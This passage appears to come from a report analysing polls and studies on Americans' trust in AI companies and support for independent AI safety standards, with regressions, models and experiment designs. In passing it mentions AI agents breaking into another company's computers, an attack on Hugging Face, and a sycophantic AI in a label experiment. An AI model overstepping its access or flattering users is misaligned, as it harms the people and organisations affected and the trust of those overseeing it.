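With the president included, the federal share rose by a factor of about 1.5, as did the states' share, so dropping the word "Congress" seems to have given the federal government no extra increase. Anthropic's 20% for the federal government also looks similar to co/efficient's result, in which at most 17% trust Congress.

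An older survey gives this explanation more support. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military, which is also part of the government. The original report, GovAI (2019), from a research centre then at Oxford, found that Americans trusted tech companies more than the government to manage AI. So people may well rate some public bodies far above "the government", but trusting a body to build AI is different from trusting it to regulate AI. A pollster could settle the matter by randomly splitting a sample into thirds and asking one third about Congress, another about the federal government, and the last about a federal agency staffed by engineers.

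Many people may want rules without ever having thought about who would enforce them. The May poll gives weak support for this. In it, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but only 51% wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility, so at least 26% called for urgent action without giving the federal government that much responsibility. All of those voters could have had the states in mind, however, because 39% wanted state governments to have a great deal of responsibility. The popularity of "none of the above" in the RAND survey also suggests that many people have no enforcer in mind. So does the conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant association between people's trust in government and their support for regulating AI.

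The lesser-evil explanation fits best for people who have a view, and many of the rest may not have thought about who would enforce the rules. In May, though, slightly more voters wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility than wanted the federal government to, which doesn't easily fit the lesser-evil explanation. The reason is probably that "responsibility" can mean a duty to behave well as well as the authority to set rules. Drivers and the police are both responsible for road safety, for example, but that doesn't mean drivers should set the speed limit. Voters who said the industry has a great deal of responsibility may have meant only that it has a duty to behave well.

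### What "independent" seems to mean

Respondents seem to use "independent" to mean outside the companies and expert in the subject. In Anthropic's survey, respondents trusted independent experts more than twice as much as any government. Independent experts were also the most popular choice of tester in Gallup's 2025 survey, and they came close to the federal government in CNBC's poll. The CNBC poll listed the federal government as another option, so "independent" there had to mean separate from government.

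The polls nearly always combine "independent" with "expert" or "scientific", so it isn't clear which word people are responding to. The 50% who trusted university researchers to build AI might have done so because the researchers don't work for a company, or because they are experts. The difference matters to anyone designing an audit, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for frontier developers or used to. A pollster could separate the two reasons by asking about experts who once worked for an AI company, experts who never have, and a panel of ordinary citizens.

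People can also trust independent experts without wanting a new body above all else. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three things that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, while 47% chose legal liability for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Some people who trust experts may prefer that they testify in court after something goes wrong.

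None of these surveys asked who should pay the auditor. Companies ordinarily pay the accountants who audit their books, and Anthropic's proposed law would have each developer hire its own evaluator. Someone who tells a pollster she supports independent review may not be picturing an inspector whose next contract depends on the company he is inspecting. The surveys also leave out who should choose the auditor, whether it must publish what it finds, and whether its staff may later take jobs at the company. A pollster could begin with the first two:

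> Suppose a law required very advanced AI systems to pass a safety test before release. The test would be run by an outside organisation [chosen by the AI company / chosen by a government agency] and paid for by [the AI company / a fee on all AI companies / taxpayers]. How much would you trust or distrust the results?
>
> Trust them a great deal / Trust them somewhat / Distrust them somewhat / Distrust them a great deal / Don't know enough to say

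Each respondent would see one of the six versions at random. With 2,000 respondents, about 1,000 would read that the company chose the tester and 1,000 that the agency did. A difference in trust of more than about 4.4 points between these groups would be hard to attribute to chance, though weighting would raise that threshold somewhat. If trust drops sharply when the company chooses but hardly changes with who pays, a lawmaker could let developers pay for audits but not choose the auditor. If trust is low in all six versions, support for audits has depended more on the word "independent" than on any particular arrangement.

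## Testing whether distrust and support go together

Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 86% favoured independent safety standards. These percentages alone don't show whether the two attitudes are linked, because they would be the same if distrustful people were much more likely than everyone else to favour standards, equally likely, or somewhat less likely.

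The percentages limit how strong the link can be. Let $x$ be the percentage of adults who both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. It can't be more than 74, because only 74% distrusted the leaders. ("Distrusted" is shorthand here, as some of these adults may have had no view.) It can't be less than 60, because only 14% did not support the standards. Even if all of them distrusted the leaders, 74 − 14 = 60% would still have given both answers.

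Support among the distrustful is $x/74$, so it lies between 81% and 100%. The remaining supporters, $86-x$, must come from the 26% of adults who did not express distrust. If $x$ is 60, they make up 26% of adults, which means everyone in that group supports the standards. If $x$ is 74, they make up only 12%, or 46% of the group. The gap in support between the distrustful and everyone else, in percentage points, is therefore

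$$100\left(\frac{x}{74}-\frac{86-x}{26}\right).$$

| | Smallest overlap | No link | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who gave both answers | 60% | 64% | 74% |
| Support among the distrustful | 81% | 86% | 100% |
| Support among everyone else | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Gap | −19 points | 0 | +54 points |

At least six in ten Americans both distrust AI company leaders and want independent standards, but this doesn't show that the two attitudes are linked. If they were unrelated, about 64% of Americans would still give both answers, since 74% of 86% is 64%.

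To settle whether distrust and support go together, a pollster would have to publish a cross-tabulation showing support for the standards among people who gave each answer about trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same people both questions, so Quinnipiac has the data, but its release gives the two results separately. With about 890 distrustful respondents and 310 others, a 6-point gap in support between the groups would be unlikely to be due to chance, assuming the design effect of 1.5 that the published margin of error implies. The table should also separate "not so much" from "none at all", which may include people with no view.

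No other pollster seems to have published such a table. The 82 pages of AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) divide voters by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by trust. Verasight also uses demographic groups. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters that covered both regulation and whether they trusted technology companies developing AI to prioritise safety. Seventy per cent did not trust them, but the group broke the answers down only by party.

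The closest substitute comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which compared views on regulation among people with different expectations of AI. Of those who expected its impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. Only 84 people were in the very positive group, but a 40-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Expecting harm from AI is different from distrusting the people who build it, though, because someone may expect criminals to misuse AI and still think its developers are doing their best.

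### What a regression adds

Even a large gap in the missing table might not mean that distrust leads people to want standards. People who think AI is dangerous may be more likely both to distrust the leaders and to want standards. Perceived risk would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both attitudes and so makes one appear to cause the other.

Suppose, for example, that half of adults think AI is dangerous, and that 88% of them distrust the leaders and 96% support standards. Among the other half, 60% distrust the leaders and 76% support standards. Within each half, trust makes no difference to support. The national totals would match Quinnipiac's, with 74% distrusting the leaders and 86% supporting standards. Support would be 88% among the distrustful and 81% among everyone else, a 7-point gap that would arise only because more of the distrustful think AI is dangerous.

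A regression deals with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. In its simplest form, a researcher fits an equation such as

$$S = b_0 + b_1C + b_2G + b_3R,$$

where $S$ is a person's support for regulation, $C$ is their trust in AI companies, $G$ is their trust in government and $R$ is how risky they think AI is. The coefficient $b_1$ is the expected difference in support between two people who differ by one unit in their trust in companies but have the same trust in government and see the same risk. In the invented example, it would be zero.

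This only works for confounders the researcher has measured. Pollsters can easily ask about political party. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats distrusted the companies on safety, compared with 58% of Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation. If the parties were the same size and trust made no difference to support within either party, support for more regulation would still be 5 or 6 points higher among the distrustful than among everyone else.

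Party may be a new confounder. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 65% for Democrats and 53% for Republicans. Omitting party from an analysis would have made little difference in 2024, but could easily mislead a researcher in 2026.

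Perceived risk is harder to handle because it may also be a result of distrust. Someone who decides that an executive is reckless may come to see his company's models as dangerous and want regulation as a result. Holding perceived risk constant would then remove part of the real effect of distrust. Researchers can't tell from the regression whether perceived risk causes distrust or results from it, so the best practice is to report the coefficient for trust both with and without perceived risk in the equation.

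### A survey where distrust predicts support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) did report both, using a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted between May and July 2023. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas to match the census on age, sex, race, education, income and region.

The researchers measured support for two kinds of policy, averaging the answers to three statements for each on a scale from 1 to 7. One set of statements was about slowing down AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in AI.

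The researchers asked people three questions about their trust in AI companies: how much they trusted companies as a part of AI systems, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. They also measured trust in government, trust in AI systems such as chatbots, and perceived risk, including the risk of human extinction.

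The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of −0.27 means that when trust in companies is one standard deviation higher, support is 0.27 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. All the regressions also control for age, sex, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. The coefficient in parentheses is not statistically significant.

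| | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | (0.05) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variation in support explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

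People who distrusted AI companies were more in favour of slowing AI down, even compared with people who saw the same risk. The effect is modest. If one person's trust in companies were one standard deviation lower than another's (1.8 points out of 7), they would score about 0.4 points higher on support for slowing AI, or 0.2 points higher if both saw the same risk. For bans, the link with distrust of companies disappears after controlling for perceived risk.

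Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support for bans mainly by changing how risky people think AI is. That could be right, but the result would look the same if fear of AI came first and caused both the distrust and the support for bans. The trust measure also overlaps with perceived risk. Someone who thinks an AI's creators are honest may still doubt that anyone can control all its future versions, because the problem is hard, and that doubt counts as distrust of the companies.

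People who trusted government more were, on average, no more in favour of slowing AI. The simple correlation was −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The regression coefficient for trust in government is positive because the regression compares people with equal trust in companies and in AI systems. People who trust government usually trust companies as well, and in this survey's regression, trust in government was associated with more support for slowing AI and trust in companies with less, by almost the same amount.

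Research on other industries fits this pattern. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites an earlier study by Pitlik and Kouba, who found that people tend to prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. If so, someone who trusts both or neither has no particular reason to want more rules. A researcher who asks only about trust in companies would miss this, so the regression should include both kinds of trust.

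But two of the three government questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct question about trust, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09 without perceived risk, and from 0.16 to 0.08 with it. Much of the original result may therefore reflect a belief that regulation can work, since people have little reason to support a rule they think nobody can enforce.

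The result for government may also be out of date. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Yet Democrats in the Annenberg survey were still much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. The 2023 regression compared people with similar politics, so these findings don't contradict it, but they are a good reason to repeat it with newer data.

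### A survey where it does not

Lundgren and Tallberg report no significant association between trust in technology companies and support for regulating AI. Before their conjoint experiment of December 2025, they asked respondents in all seven countries how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". After the experiment, they asked how much confidence respondents had in technology companies. Their regression controls for perceived risk, trust in government, knowledge of AI, ideology, age, gender, education, income, occupation and country.

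The full results, in the paper's supplement, are less clear-cut than that summary. Both versions of the regression gave positive coefficients for high trust, meaning that people with high trust in technology firms favoured regulation slightly more than similar people with low trust.

The first version uses the answer on the 1 to 7 scale as the outcome. People with high trust scored 0.133 points higher than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.080. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, and an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to pass the 5% test. This one narrowly fails, with a 95% range from −0.02 to 0.29.

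The second version is a logit model, like the one in the RAND study. It estimates the chance that a person chose 5 or above, meaning they at least somewhat agreed. The coefficient for high trust is 0.262, with a standard error of 0.116, which does pass the 5% test. The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of agreeing are $e^{0.262}$, or about 1.3, times as high for high-trust people. If 70% of low-trust people agreed, about 75% of otherwise similar high-trust people would.

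The asterisks in the table add to the confusion. The first coefficient has one and the second has two, which the note defines as significant at the 5% and 1% levels. But the standard errors imply p-values of about 0.10 and 0.02, so the asterisks appear to follow looser thresholds than the note gives. They also mark both results as significant, while the main text suggests that neither is.

One barely significant result out of two is weak evidence that trust makes people favour regulation, especially since Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this analysis in advance. But their estimate is precise enough to rule out a negative effect as large as the one in the 2023 survey. The high-trust and low-trust groups differ by about 4 points on the trust scale, so the coefficient from Bullock and colleagues implies that, with perceived risk held constant, the high-trust group should score about half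 a point lower on support. The range in the seven-country survey goes no lower than −0.02, so chance alone does not explain the disagreement.

### Explanations that don't go far enough

The two regressions have different controls (only the 2023 one includes trust in AI systems, for example), but the studies' results differ even without controls. In the 2023 survey, trust in companies had a simple correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI and −0.26 with support for bans. In the seven-country survey, the simple correlation between trust in companies and support was 0.04.

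The published correlations also make it possible to give both studies the same single control. If $r_{ST}$ is the correlation between support and trust, $r_{SR}$ the one between support and perceived risk, and $r_{RT}$ the one between perceived risk and trust, then the standardised coefficient for trust with only perceived risk held constant is

$$b=\frac{r_{ST}-r_{SR}\,r_{RT}}{1-r_{RT}^2}.$$

Adding the control gives −0.21 for slowing AI in the 2023 survey and 0.09 for regulation in the seven-country survey. Both figures move a fair amount in the same direction, but they still have opposite signs.

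A ceiling effect is another possibility. If nearly everyone supports regulation, there is little variation left for trust or anything else to explain. This is a problem for a yes-or-no question with 86% support, but less so for the seven-country survey. Support there averaged 5.28 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.63, about the same as for the scale on slowing AI (1.56). Other predictors were also clearly related to support, which was about 0.6 points higher among people who saw high risk than among those who saw low risk, and about 0.7 points higher among people with high education than among those with low education. The ceiling may matter in China, where the average was 5.59 and the standard deviation only 1.00.

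Measurement error could also weaken the measured link. Lundgren and Tallberg used one question for each attitude, while Bullock and colleagues averaged three, which cancels out some of the random error in individual answers. Judging by the reliability figures that Bullock's team report, their correlation of −0.41 would have weakened to about −0.28 with single questions. Most of the difference between −0.41 and 0.04 would remain.

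**Country mix.** The seven-country regression compares people only with others in their own country, so the result can't come from, say, the Chinese being both more trusting and more in favour of regulation than Germans. But it gives one average effect for all seven countries, and Americans are only a seventh of the sample, so the relationship among Americans could be the opposite. High-trust Americans could score half a point lower than low-trust Americans, as the 2023 survey implies, and the overall figure would still be 0.133 if high-trust people elsewhere scored about a quarter of a point higher than low-trust people there.

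Country mix therefore remains a possible explanation, and Lundgren and Tallberg could test it by running their regression on the 2,012 Americans alone. This would also help check whether the link in the United States has weakened since 2023, although the different wording would still complicate the comparison.

Acquiescence could also hide a negative link, since some people would agree both that AI requires regulation and that they have confidence in technology companies. But it would have to account for about a quarter of the variation in both answers to turn a correlation of −0.28 into 0.04, and it appears to be weaker than that. The risk question in the seven-country survey ran from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"), so people who simply prefer high numbers would have reported both high risk and high trust. Yet the correlation between risk and trust was −0.37.

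The 2023 survey offers another check because it asked people both whether they supported regulation that slows AI down and whether they opposed it. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would have added up to 8. They added up to 8.3, so people were only slightly too ready to agree. The three statements about bans had no reversed version, though, so people who tend to agree with any statement could have had more influence on those results. That may partly explain why the link with distrust was weaker for bans than for slowing AI.

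### The question matters most

Trust and perceived risk had similar correlations in the two surveys (−0.39 and −0.37), with people who distrusted the companies tending to see AI as riskier. The surveys differ in how strongly trust and perceived risk relate to views on policy. The best explanation for this difference is that "AI requires regulation" and "slow down AI" measure different opinions.

| Policy question | Correlation with a negative view of AI | Correlation with trust in companies |
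|---|---|---|
| AI requires regulation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | about 0.3 | not reported |
| Slow down AI development (Bullock and colleagues) | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| Ban some advanced AI (Bullock and colleagues) | 0.64 | −0.26 |

(The Annenberg figure is a rough calculation from the published percentages. Its measure of a negative view is the expected impact of AI, while the other two studies asked about risk.)

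People can agree that AI requires regulation without being worried about it or wanting to restrict it much, although it is much harder to like AI and also want to slow it down. A businesswoman who sells AI software may want clear rules so that customers will buy it. In the seven-country survey, Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most likely to say it requires regulation. In the United States, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that 60% wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential negative impact on society, including a majority of people who view AI favourably.

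A German study allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered a general question about regulation and one about how strict it should be. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the polling firm FORSA conducted for the German government in June 2023. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. Respondents were also asked whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

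The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the answers in a survey depend on one another. An arrow from one answer to another means that the first helps to predict the second, even when the other answers with arrows to the second are known. A computer program chose the arrows that best fitted the data, within rules the researchers set. For example, no arrow could run from an opinion about AI to age or political preference. The arrows show which answers go together, but they don't prove that one causes another.

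Trust appears nowhere in this network because the researchers had no trust variable to include. Three answers pointed directly to support for legal requirements:

- People's view of the EU rules accounted for 33% of the variation in support. Among those who thought the rules too strict, 73% still wanted legal requirements, compared with 93% of those who thought them not strict enough.
- Voting intention accounted for 13%, with support at 94% on the left and 88% on the right.
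- Having recently seen or heard about AI in the media accounted for 12%. Support was 92% among people who had and 82% among those who had not.

Trust could explain some of what appears in the network as an effect of party or of views of the EU, so Cremaschi and colleagues can't say whether distrustful Germans are more in favour of regulation.

In the network, the link between perceived risk and support for regulation depends on which question is asked. Of the people who strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed that they had this fear. Multiplying the published probabilities through the network gives support for legal requirements of about 91% in the fearful group and 88% in the unafraid group. The groups therefore differed by 31 points on whether the rules should be stricter, but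 by only about 3 points on whether there should be legal requirements at all.

Differences in country, sample and year can't explain that contrast, because both answers came from the same interviews. A ceiling effect probably explains part of it, since 90% already favoured legal requirements and fear could increase support only slightly. The ceiling is also a result of the wording, because a question that nearly everyone can agree with hides most differences between people.

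Trust may also affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. In the conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in technology companies still preferred government to industry as the rule-maker, but only slightly, and less strongly than people with lower trust did. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it makes sense, because someone who trusts OpenAI can agree that AI needs rules and be content for OpenAI to write them.

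### What Quinnipiac's missing table might show

Quinnipiac's question on standards falls between these. Optimists can support requirements in general, but this question also mentions independence and slower development, so support should be more closely linked to distrust than it is for "AI requires regulation". The link is probably weaker than in the 2023 survey, because the question is still much milder than a proposal to slow AI on purpose.

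The two studies lead to quite different predictions for the table. Both predictions are based on the assumptions that distrust and support vary by degree, each following a bell curve, and that Quinnipiac's questions divide people at the points that produce 74% and 86%.

| If the link is as strong as in | Support among the distrustful | Support among everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 2023 survey, on slowing AI (Bullock and colleagues) | 91% | 73% | 18 points |
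| the seven-country survey (Lundgren and Tallberg) | 86% | 87% | −1 point |

These predictions use the simple correlations because a cross-tabulation has no controls. Quinnipiac's sample is large enough to detect a gap of about 6 points, so the table could show which study better predicts support for independent standards. A gap of 5 to 10 points seems most likely, and perceived risk and party could account for much of it. If the gap were near 18 points, distrust would be a serious candidate for explaining support, but only an experiment could show whether changing people's trust changes what they want from the law.

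## Testing cause in both directions

Even if Quinnipiac published the missing table, readers could not tell from it which attitude came first. Distrust of AI company leaders might lead people to want independent standards, and whether outside checks exist might affect how much people trust the leaders. Researchers can test both possibilities in experiments by giving information to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

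Few researchers have run experiments like this on AI companies. Most of the evidence on the first possibility comes from economics and environmental politics.

### Why people might want rules from a government they distrust

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people with bad governments want more government intervention in the economy. Co/efficient's poll raised the same puzzle, since many of its voters wanted more federal regulation of AI but didn't trust Congress to do it responsibly. The paper's answer is a four-step model of an imaginary society.

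1. Everyone grows up either civic or uncivic. The share of civic people is $\alpha$.
2. Anyone can open a business, which produces between 0 and 1 units of output, or ½ on average. If the owner is uncivic, the business also does $e$ units of harm to society, through pollution or dangerous goods, say. The model sets $e$ above 1, so the harm always exceeds the output. Civic owners do no harm.
3. Before any business opens, people vote on whether owners should need an official's permission. Officials come from the same population as everyone else and can't tell which owners are civic.
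4. If people vote for regulation, civic officials refuse every application. Uncivic officials say yes to anyone who pays a bribe, which civic owners refuse to do.

An uncivic official makes the most money by asking for a bribe of ½, which only the more productive half of uncivic owners will pay. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners, society's net output per person is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} - (1-\alpha)e \quad \text{without regulation, and} \quad R = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}-e\right) \quad \text{with it.}$$

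The term $(1-\alpha)^2$ is the chance that an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, and ¾ is the average output of the owners who pay.

Suppose that $e$ is 2 and nobody in the society is civic. Without regulation, everyone opens a business, produces ½ and does 2 units of harm, for a net loss of 1.5 per person. With regulation, every official takes bribes, but having to pay a bribe still keeps half the businesses from opening. The loss falls to 0.625, so people are better off with corrupt officials than with none. They would be better off again if nobody could open a business, so they want more control than they have.

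They would vote against regulation if they trusted one another enough. When $e$ is 2, regulation is worth having once more than about 27% of people are uncivic.

Aghion and colleagues tested the model with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about trust since 1981. Across 57 countries, those where more people said "you can't be too careful" in dealing with others also required more steps to open a business, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. Among countries with the same income, education and population, one where the share of people with no confidence in major companies was 10 percentage points higher also required about 16% more steps. The correlation does not hold among poor countries alone, partly because several former communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation.

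Comparisons between people in the same country are closer to the question about AI. People who distrusted major companies scored 0.2 points higher than those who trusted them on a 1-to-10 scale of support for the government taking more responsibility for providing for people. The difference is small, but with almost 64,000 respondents it is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who distrusted civil servants scored about the same as those who trusted them, so distrust of officials did not seem to reduce support for government responsibility. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and people who distrusted their government were 3 points more likely to.

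These are all correlations, and Aghion and his co-authors call them "consistent with, if not proving" an effect of distrust on demand for regulation. They explain that the effect is hard to prove because most things that change how much people in a country trust one another, such as being colonised by France or by England, could also have changed its regulations directly.

Applying the model to AI raises two more problems. First, the surveys asked about competition, wages and state planning, and wanting the government to set wages is very different from wanting someone to test a chatbot.

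The other problem is that distrust and danger are almost the same thing in the model. The harm people expect is $(1-\alpha)e$, the share of uncivic people multiplied by the damage each one does, and a rise in either can make people want regulation. If $e$ is 10 instead of 2, regulation is worth having once about 5% of people are uncivic. A voter who thinks nine in ten AI executives are decent people could therefore want strict rules because she thinks the tenth could do enormous damage. The model also assumes that decent people do no harm, but many people worried about AI fear that a careful, honest company could lose control of its system.

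### What company promises do to support for law

If distrust makes people want outside rules, good behaviour by companies should make them want those rules less. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this for environmental policy. Their experiments measured how three groups that press for environmental regulation responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were voters, government officials and activists, and the conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists.

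Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

This is good evidence that what companies do can weaken support for a law, but trust may not be the reason. Writing for Stanford GSB (2019), the university's business school, Malhotra described firms as signalling that they are trying to solve the problem themselves and that expensive regulation is unnecessary. A voter can accept that without thinking any better of the firms. If every factory in town has fitted filters, there is less smoke to regulate, even if she still thinks the owners are crooks. This would also explain why it matters that every company joins, because one factory without filters leaves some of the smoke. (It could also be that an industry looks more sincere when nobody holds out.)

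Two other studies found that when companies announce a change in their practices, support for a law requiring the same change can instead go up, depending on people's politics. This may be because the announcement draws attention to a problem that people had not thought needed a law.

The AI executives' voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could either lower or raise support for independent safety standards. Some people may decide that the companies now have safety under control. Others may conclude that if the executives think their products need restraining, the restraints should be compulsory. Quinnipiac polled before the accord, so it could repeat its standards question and look for a change, but people will have seen other AI news in the meantime. A cleaner test would describe the accord to a random half of a new sample before asking the question, although many people in the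 other half will already have heard of it.

Experiments make up a small part of research on attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications released by March 2025. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and about 12% (roughly 31) used survey experiments. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, but only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust.

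*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compared AI researchers with the general public, reports an experiment that comes fairly close to the question. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had experiences of its own. In one version of the question the company had safeguards, in another it had none, and a third version served as a control. The version people read had a large effect, accounting for about 12% of the variation in their support for the company's project.

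However, safeguards both make a project less dangerous and make its managers look more responsible, so the result doesn't separate trust from perceived risk. The question was also about support for the project, and someone could approve of a well-run project and still want the law to require its safeguards.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured support for regulation after changing people's trust in AI company leaders but not their other beliefs about AI. So far, the claim that distrust drives support for independent standards is based on correlations and on analogies with other industries, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not find such a correlation in the seven countries they studied.

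### Whether outside checks raise trust

*Regulation and Distrust* gives a reason to doubt the common hope among executives and lawmakers that outside checks will make the public trust AI more. In its model, regulation keeps trust low. Uncivic people can collect bribes only if businesses need permission to open, so families who expect a corrupt, regulated future raise uncivic children. The closest equivalent in AI would be an evaluator who passes any model for a fee.

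The end of communism gave Aghion and his co-authors a rough test of how regulation affects trust. Governments that had controlled nearly all business suddenly allowed private companies, while keeping many corrupt regulations. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who distrusted civil servants rose about 12 points more in these countries than in other developed ones. Distrust of companies seems to have risen more as well, but that difference could be due to chance. Ending state control evidently didn't make people trust business more. But incomes and jobs were collapsing at the same time, and the researchers' statistical controls for the economy can't remove all doubt about the cause.

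Experiments on AI are more direct, but they mostly test trust in a product or project. In two Belgian experiments, researchers described a project involving AI and randomly varied what else people read about it, such as information on legal compliance, ethical AI and how the project gathered data. The first experiment compared 12 versions and the second 8.

In the first experiment, the added information made little difference to people's trust in the project, their support for the policy or their willingness to share their data. The second experiment gave similar results, although information about fairness and technical robustness may have helped slightly. The researchers did not consider that finding reliable. People's existing attitudes explained much more of the variation in their answers than the added information did.

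Those results suggest that a paragraph about "ethical AI", which any project can put in its brochure, may have little effect. A certificate from an outside examiner could work better if people believe the examiner would refuse to certify a bad system. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of labels for AI systems, one interviewee wanted "something centralized, such that not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others thought it would be enough if people could read and check the certification rules themselves.

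Another interviewee distinguished trust in AI generally from trust in a label describing one model's performance. The same distinction applies to company leaders, since a certificate for a model would not settle the bookkeeper's doubts about the chief executive's goodwill.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested warnings instead of certificates. In it, 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their personal lives with a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell people what they want to hear. Randomly assigned groups saw one of three warning labels or no label. The mildest label, a basic disclosure about AI, had no detectable effect.

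The two stronger labels, one about the system's sycophancy and one about its impact, lowered trust slightly. Moral trust in the system fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the sycophancy label and 0.16 with the impact label, and trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with either. A randomly chosen person who had seen the sycophancy label would have less moral trust than a randomly chosen person who had seen no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

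The labels had even less effect on how much the system's advice influenced people. So a message can change how much people say they trust a system without changing their behaviour much. The same might be true of a certificate, although good news about a system could affect people differently from a warning.

### Asking people to predict their own trust

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) is unusual in asking specifically about trust in AI companies. Just Capital promotes responsible business and sells companies data on how well they meet public expectations. It surveyed an opt-in online sample of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026.

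Of these, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. Another survey question was whether a pause would increase people's trust.

| | All adults | Daily AI users | Opponents of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI models more | 55% | 72% | 21% |
| Would trust AI companies more | 51% | 54% | 31% |

Just Capital titled these results "A pause would drive trust". But the respondents were only predicting how they would feel, and those predictions may be unreliable for several reasons.

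People who like the idea of a pause can easily express that support again by saying a pause would increase their trust. Many people seem to have done this. Opponents of a pause were much less likely than others to predict more trust, although a pause that made AI safer ought to reassure some people who had opposed it as too expensive.

The question also mentions no event that led to the pause. A real pause would have a reason, which might be that a company's AI agents had just broken into another company's computers. People would hear about the break-in and the pause together, and the break-in could easily reduce their trust more than the pause raised it. People answering the question also can't foresee what would happen afterwards, when the companies resumed work and said whether they had found anything.

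Many of the predictions were also weak. Only 18% of adults said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies a lot, while 33% said a little. Among those who said a pause would make no difference, 43% gave the reason that it wouldn't change their distrust of AI, so some of the most distrustful people don't expect a pause to increase their trust.

Even if the predictions are accurate, they say little about independent checks, because the question about a pause doesn't specify who would evaluate the models. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 18% chose a coalition of AI technology leaders, and 20% weren't sure. (A summary on its website, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, attributes the 23% to daily AI users. The full report gives it as the figure for all adults.)

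Daily users in the survey were more likely than average both to support a pause (78%) and to want the industry coalition to monitor safety (29%). If distrust of the companies were the main reason for wanting more careful releases, the strongest supporters of a pause should have been less willing than others to let the industry supervise itself. Perhaps people who use AI every day have seen it make enough mistakes to want more testing, whoever does it. Daily users also expected a pause to increase their trust in the models much more than their trust in the companies.

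To find out whether checks raise trust, a pollster should tell a random half of the sample about a check that has taken place, ask everyone how much they trust the leaders now, and compare the two halves. This is better than asking people what would change their minds.

### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment on the effect of distrust has to change how people see AI company leaders without changing how dangerous they think AI is. Most real news changes both. The attack on Hugging Face made OpenAI's leaders look careless and its agents look dangerous, so if reading about it increased support for standards, researchers couldn't tell which impression caused the increase.

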